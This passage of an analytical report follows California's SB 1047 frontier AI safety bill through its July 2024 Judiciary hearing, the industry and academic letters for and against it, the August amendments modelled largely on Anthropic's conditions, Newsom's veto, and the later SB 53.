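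Damon Connolly, a Democratic member, asked the opponents whether it was wise to rely on voluntary commitments when the possible harms were catastrophic. He also asked how anyone could be confident that companies would keep their commitments, and whether the opponents had signed them. Stoica addressed the general question but not the last one, and Bennett didn't respond. No frontier developer was at the witness table to answer for the companies that had made the commitments.

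Stoica thought mandates were premature because the bill dealt with "hypothetical risks" and relied on tests that were hypothetical too. He proposed funding a research institute to study how models work, develop credible benchmarks and publish them. Developers would run the benchmarks or see others run them, and pressure from customers and peers would make them improve. If companies still didn't act once researchers understood the risks and tests, the state could require them to.

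The proposal addressed a weakness in the bill, which required each company to design adequate tests without supplying an agreed method. But public benchmarks work best when a good score helps sell a product, and a company has less reason to publicize how well its model can help someone build a biological weapon. Outsiders also can't test a model before release unless the company gives them access, and after release an open model may be impossible to recall.

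Stoica also claimed that the bill treated limits on cost and computing power as the way to make models safe, and pointed out that safer cars and planes cost more to build. But the bill set no such limits. A company could train a model of any size if it met the duties that applied above the thresholds. Perhaps the stronger form of his objection was that the thresholds might have encouraged some developers to stay just below them.

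Hendrycks replied that voluntary promises did not reliably ensure safety. He said that Meta and Microsoft had disbanded their responsible AI teams and that safety staff had been leaving OpenAI. Those examples showed that a company could change its priorities without asking anyone, though they didn't prove that any company had broken a testing commitment. The bill would have made it harder for a company whose priorities had changed to drop its testing too.

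The two sides also argued over the history of cars. Stoica noted that governments had not regulated them in 1900. Wiener answered that a "massive number of people had died" by the time regulation came in the 1960s. Connolly asked whether the state should wait for a catastrophe before regulating for safety.

### Patterson's doubts, Kalra's support and the vote

Patterson said that people from around the world had contacted him since the Privacy Committee's hearing. He liked the idea of testing the models, but wondered whether the state could begin with tests and reports before imposing penalties that might drive investment away. The bill delayed civil penalties until 2026, though neither he nor Wiener mentioned this. When Wiener called his own approach light touch, Patterson replied that nobody else had described the bill to him that way, "pro or opponent".

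He also asked whether Newsom would support it, since the Governor had seemed to favor a more hands-off approach in his public remarks. "I speak for Scott Wiener, not Gavin Newsom," Wiener answered. He said he and the Governor both wanted to avoid stifling innovation, and he would welcome the administration's views. He added that the Legislature had not overridden a veto in almost half a century, so the bill would need Newsom's signature. Patterson suggested that the Legislature should override one occasionally.

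Kalra supported the bill and seconded the motion to pass it. During the questions, he said that many companies had already committed to similar standards, and in some cases to stronger ones. He said that neither he, representing San Jose, nor Wiener, representing San Francisco, wanted to stifle the innovation in and between those cities. He thought the bill struck "the appropriate balance" and praised Wiener's six-page written response to critics.

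The bill passed later in the hearing. Kalra lifted the call, the secretary read the roll again, and Kalra announced that the bill was "out", meaning it had at least the seven ayes it needed to leave the committee. He then gave latecomers another chance to add their votes.

CalMatters' transcript has only the words "Roll Call" where the members' names and votes should be. The California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary For 7/3/2024* (2024) records that the Assembly amended the bill the day after the hearing and sent it to Appropriations, but does not give the committee's vote count. Neither record shows whether Patterson, who had not voted on the bill in June, voted this time.

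## The opposition outside the hearing and the August amendments

Six weeks after the Judiciary hearing, on 15 August, SB 1047 passed the Assembly Appropriations Committee with amendments that removed several of the provisions its critics most disliked. Investors and technology companies had been writing to Sacramento against the bill since June, and most seemed to want it stopped. The amendments much more closely follow a letter from Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude, which offered to support the bill if the Legislature rewrote it.

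### The letters of June

Y Combinator published its letter on 21 June, three days after the Privacy Committee's hearing. Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) reported that more than 140 startup founders had signed it and that it was addressed to Kalra and Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the two committees then handling the bill.

The founders objected most to holding developers responsible for other people's misuse. In the passage reproduced in Geek News Central's *‘Little Tech’ Brings A Big Flex To Sacramento* (2024), they wrote that responsibility should rest "with those who abuse these tools", because developers can't predict every use. They also wrote that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". They doubted that 10^26 operations would remain a good measure of risk, and feared that the shutdown rule would effectively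 ban open-source AI. They asked for a "balanced approach", but Wiener complained ten days later that he was still waiting for a detailed proposal.

In an interview that Andreessen Horowitz published on 19 June, Anjney Midha, a partner at the firm, argued for regulating "specific high-risk applications and malicious end users" instead of models. He predicted that most startups would otherwise have to move to friendlier states or countries. His proposal would have left the developer of a general-purpose model with no duty to test it before release, and another law probably wouldn't deter someone planning a mass-casualty attack.

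The firm then published an open letter arguing that the bill would stifle open-source AI. Fortune (2024) places the letter about a week before Wiener's reply. In *Lies and deception*, Garrison Lovely later disputed another of the firm's claims, that developers would have to prove their models couldn't possibly be used for any of the listed hazards. Lovely was right to call it false, since the bill required only reasonable assurance.

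Other opponents objected to text that had already been removed or soon would be. In a June letter on the website of the International Center for Law & Economics (2024), a coalition of think tanks listed the limited duty exemption first among its objections. The Privacy Committee removed the exemption that same month. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, launched a petition in the week of the Y Combinator letter. Its undated page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, still contains the catch-22 objection that the Chamber of Commerce had raised about the limited duty exemption.

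That page also reproduces an example from Dean Ball, a fellow at the Mercatus Center. In Ball's example, a hacker with poor English asks a chatbot for a professional-sounding email and uses it to steal passwords at a wastewater plant, and the chatbot's developer is then investigated for perjury. The example shows how hard it is to judge a user's intent from one harmless-looking request, but it misdescribes the bill. A developer would not commit perjury by failing to foresee the email, and a polite message from a fake IT director would hardly count as the "precise instructions" in the 3 July text.

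Meta's objection was harder to fix with an amendment. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, wrote to Wiener in June that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the testing the bill called for, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. He wrote that Meta shared Wiener's goals, but he thought the bill put unrealistic obligations on open-source providers. The Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) quotes Kevin McKinley, the company's state policy manager, telling the newspaper's editors in early August that it was "a really hard bill to red line and fix".

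Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, as The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported on 12 August. Its formal position in July was "oppose unless amended", so it was open to a deal, at least in principle. The Markup also noted that Google, Meta and Microsoft wrote long letters but said little in them about the whistleblower rules.

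### Wiener's reply of 1 July

In the letter that Kalra praised at the hearing, Wiener (2024) accused Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz of spreading "highly inflammatory distortions". His arguments about prison, open source and companies leaving the state were much the same as those he made to the committee the next day.

He also disputed the claim that startups would face new liability, citing the $100 million threshold and the tort law that already applied to them. His description of the new enforcement powers contains the same error as his answer to Patterson the next day, but the error is harder to excuse in a letter meant to correct other people's facts than in a live exchange. He wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety work "and if a catastrophe then occurs".

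Y Combinator had warned that courts might treat a search engine as a "frontier model". Wiener answered that the bill didn't use the term. The term did appear in the name of the Frontier Model Division, but the bill's duties depended on the definition of a covered model, and he was right that the definition's thresholds excluded ordinary software.

He conceded that a fixed number of operations might not track risk as the technology changed, and pointed to the Division's power to reset the number from 2027. He also accepted that the bill's language could be clearer and asked critics to send him alternatives. He maintained that the shutdown rule had never required a kill switch in copies outside the developer's control, but he had amended the bill anyway to make this "crystal clear".

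### The second round in August

Andreessen Horowitz was not persuaded that the bill was clear. On 2 August its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, sent a 14-page reply, this time based on a close reading of the text. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) pointed out that the definition of full shutdown mentioned the developer's control only for derivatives, not for the covered model itself, and that the bill defined "reasonable assurance" only by what the term did not mean. It also complained that competitors might obtain a developer's confidential safety reports through a public records request.

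The firm also had a fair point about fine-tuning. Wiener had written that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million, but a company could also become a developer by fine-tuning a covered model with 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever the cost.

The rest of the letter's argument is weaker. The letter cites the existence of at least three models above 3 × 10^25 operations as evidence that the bill would soon reach many startups. But those figures are for training a model from scratch, whereas the bill's lower threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and no covered model existed. To show that startups spend more than $100 million on training, the letter cites the money some of them had raised from investors, but that is not the computing cost of one model.

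Ramaswamy also argued that the bill was unconstitutional under the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that bars a state from burdening interstate trade far out of proportion to the local benefit. He added that nothing in the bill tied its duties to California, so developers could escape them by moving away. These two arguments are hard to reconcile, since a law that out-of-state developers can ignore doesn't burden them much. But lawyers often make alternative arguments, and a court would have had to accept only one. The firm asked Wiener to "seriously reconsider" the perjury provision and offered no replacement text for the rest.

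Academic critics became more prominent in the same weeks. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, publicly opposed the bill in early August, joining Stoica, who had testified in July. On 8 August the open-source organizations Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face sent a joint letter in which they asked for the law to divide responsibility between developers and deployers according to how far each could cause or prevent a harm (Mozilla, 2024).

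### The supporters' case

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, supported the bill. The Markup dates their support to early August, but Wiener had already cited their endorsements in a letter of 1 July. Politico reported a poll, commissioned by the Center for AI Safety, in which 77% of likely voters supported SB 1047. Most of those voters had probably never heard of the bill before the pollster described it to them.

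Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice argued that the companies were frightened because "liability is alien to tech", while makers of most other products had faced it for years. Wiener argued that voluntary promises depended on who ran a company and how much pressure it was under to make money, and that the federal government was unlikely to act.

Bauer-Kahan told The Markup that she had helped add the protections in the whistleblower amendments because industry insiders felt muzzled by nondisclosure agreements, and that protection shouldn't stop at known risks. Her explanation does not appear in the committee papers, and it makes it more likely that the employees' open letter of June influenced the July text.

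One of the signatories, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, said the bill would have prevented or exposed a safety violation he witnessed in 2022, when Microsoft gave an OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval. This is doubtful, because no known model had reached the bill's thresholds even by June 2024. The bill would therefore have placed no duties on OpenAI in 2022 and given its employees no protection.

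### Anthropic's conditions

On 23 July, Anthropic wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, that it did not support the bill as it stood (Anthropic, 2024). It would support the bill if the Legislature made all of the changes listed in the letter, and "may or may not" support it if the Legislature made only some of them.

The company agreed with Wiener that catastrophic misuse was a serious possibility and that the market alone didn't give developers enough reason to prevent it. It disagreed about when the state should step in. Under its proposal, a developer would have to write and publish a safety and security protocol, but officials would not judge its contents in advance. If defects in the protocol then materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability even if someone else had misused the model.

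Anthropic's reason was that nobody yet knew what good practice looked like. Its leaders had spent months on the company's safety policy, but found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. A state office with no experience of building such models might well write the wrong rules. The letter also addresses Y Combinator's argument about misuse. A laptop maker can't stop a terrorist from using a laptop, but a developer can in principle train a model to refuse to help one, so it makes sense to expect some care from the developer.

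Deterrence has a weakness when the harms are this large, because a company can't lose more than it owns. The threat of a lawsuit is no stronger for a disaster ten times the size of one that would already bankrupt the company. But Anthropic's proposal would also have let the state act before any harm if a company failed to write, publish or follow a protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk.

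### What changed on 15 August

The Appropriations Committee holds bills that cost the state money on a "suspense file" and decides on many of them in one sitting. SB 1047 passed the committee on 15 August with amendments that were formally Wiener's own. Nathan Calvin described them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Five of the amendments replaced provisions at the center of the dispute.

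| | 3 July text | 15 August amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Sworn filings | Certificates of compliance under penalty of perjury | Statements of compliance, with no new criminal liability |
| State office | Frontier Model Division, under a five-member board | No Division; main tasks go to the Government Operations Agency, under a nine-member board |
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
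| Civil penalties | No harm needed | Only for violations that cause harm or an imminent risk to public safety |
| Fine-tuning that creates a new covered model | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | The same, at a computing cost above $10 million |

Nobody can attribute the removal of the perjury provision to a single letter. Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz had been its loudest critics, and Anthropic had asked for its removal as a minor point. The change deprived opponents of their best slogan but weakened the bill little in practice, because an executive who lied to the Attorney General might still have broken existing law on false filings.

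Anthropic had asked the Legislature to abolish the Frontier Model Division and give its power over the thresholds to the Government Operations Agency, and the amendments did both. Wiener had also told an audience at Y Combinator in July that he was open to dropping the Division. But according to the June analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the Division would already have been part of the Government Operations Agency, so its work moved up one level within the agency. The agency would still issue safety guidance and would now write binding rules for auditors, whereas Anthropic had wanted it only to raise the thresholds. In a second letter, in August, Anthropic (2024) complained that the auditing rules and the agency still allowed some enforcement before harm occurred.

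The August amendments held developers to a standard of reasonable care. Suppose a company ran every test that a careful competitor would run, and the results were inconclusive. Its protocol might have failed under the July text, because inconclusive tests don't give much assurance about the model. Under the August text, the company could argue that it had done what a reasonable developer would do, which is the usual question in a negligence case. Lovely considers reasonable care an even lower standard. The difference was limited because the bill kept its separate ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

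Andreessen Horowitz had complained about the old phrase. Anthropic had used the new one, "reasonable care", when it asked that the quality of a company's protocol count in deciding whether the company had taken such care. The amendments included protocol quality as a factor. The 3 July text already had a very similar factor in its list for jury instructions, three weeks before Anthropic wrote, so the idea may have come from the Judiciary Committee.

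Under the August amendments, the Attorney General could seek civil penalties only once a violation had caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety, according to Calvin's overview. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* wrongly reported that the Attorney General could not sue over negligent safety practices before a "catastrophic event"; harm can fall far short of catastrophe. The article also credited Anthropic with suggesting the change, but Anthropic had wanted to keep enforcement against companies that published no protocol or lied about one. The amendments spared even those companies civil penalties until their violations caused harm or an imminent risk, so developers got more on this point than Anthropic had requested.

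The provisions on court orders moved slightly in the opposite direction. The amendments dropped the explicit references to shutdown and deletion, but they also brought the test for an injunction closer to ordinary California law, under which a threat of irreparable injury can be enough. Overall, the change brought the bill closer to how Wiener had wrongly described it in July.

Anthropic had proposed a threshold of $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. Wiener adopted only the $10 million figure. Under Anthropic's proposal, the threshold for a model that cost $500 million would have been $50 million.

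The new $10 million figure would have changed very little at first. At $100 million for 10^26 operations, anyone who reached the old threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations would already have spent $30 million. The dollar test would matter only once the price of computing fell to a third of that level. Its main effect was to limit the agency, which could lower the number of operations from 2027, as the Privacy Committee's staff had wanted, but could not change the dollar amount.

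The version of California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) sent to the Governor counts a fine-tuned copy below the operations threshold as a covered model derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, that excludes the cheap alterations that worried the staff most. This was probably a drafting mistake, since the protocol still had to address later modifications.

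Several smaller changes also match Anthropic's list. Developers would publish redacted protocols, record specific tests before release instead of before training, and no longer have to publish uniform prices, though Calvin credits the last change to startups as well as larger companies. The bill kept two provisions that Anthropic had wanted changed, the duty of cluster operators to check their customers and the catch-all category of critical harm.

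Two changes in the final text address complaints in Andreessen Horowitz's August letter. One limited the definition of full shutdown to models "controlled by a developer", and the other exempted protocols and audit reports from public records requests. No published explanation connects either change to the firm. Wiener said only that he had addressed "the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry".

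### The veto and SB 53

The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 on 28 August (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*), and the Senate approved the amended version the next day. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, so neither the July enforcement scheme nor the August one took effect. In his veto message (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and could give the public a false sense of security when smaller models might prove just as dangerous.

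A year later, Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, as KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reported. The law has been in force since January 2026. Like the July 2024 text, it lets the Attorney General seek penalties before anyone is hurt, but the maximum is $1 million per violation. The July text would have allowed $100 million for a first violation involving a model with $1 billion in training compute. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, while the July text covered a developer's whole staff and its contractors. Unlike the July text, SB 53 lets the whistleblowers it protects recover their legal fees if they sue and win.
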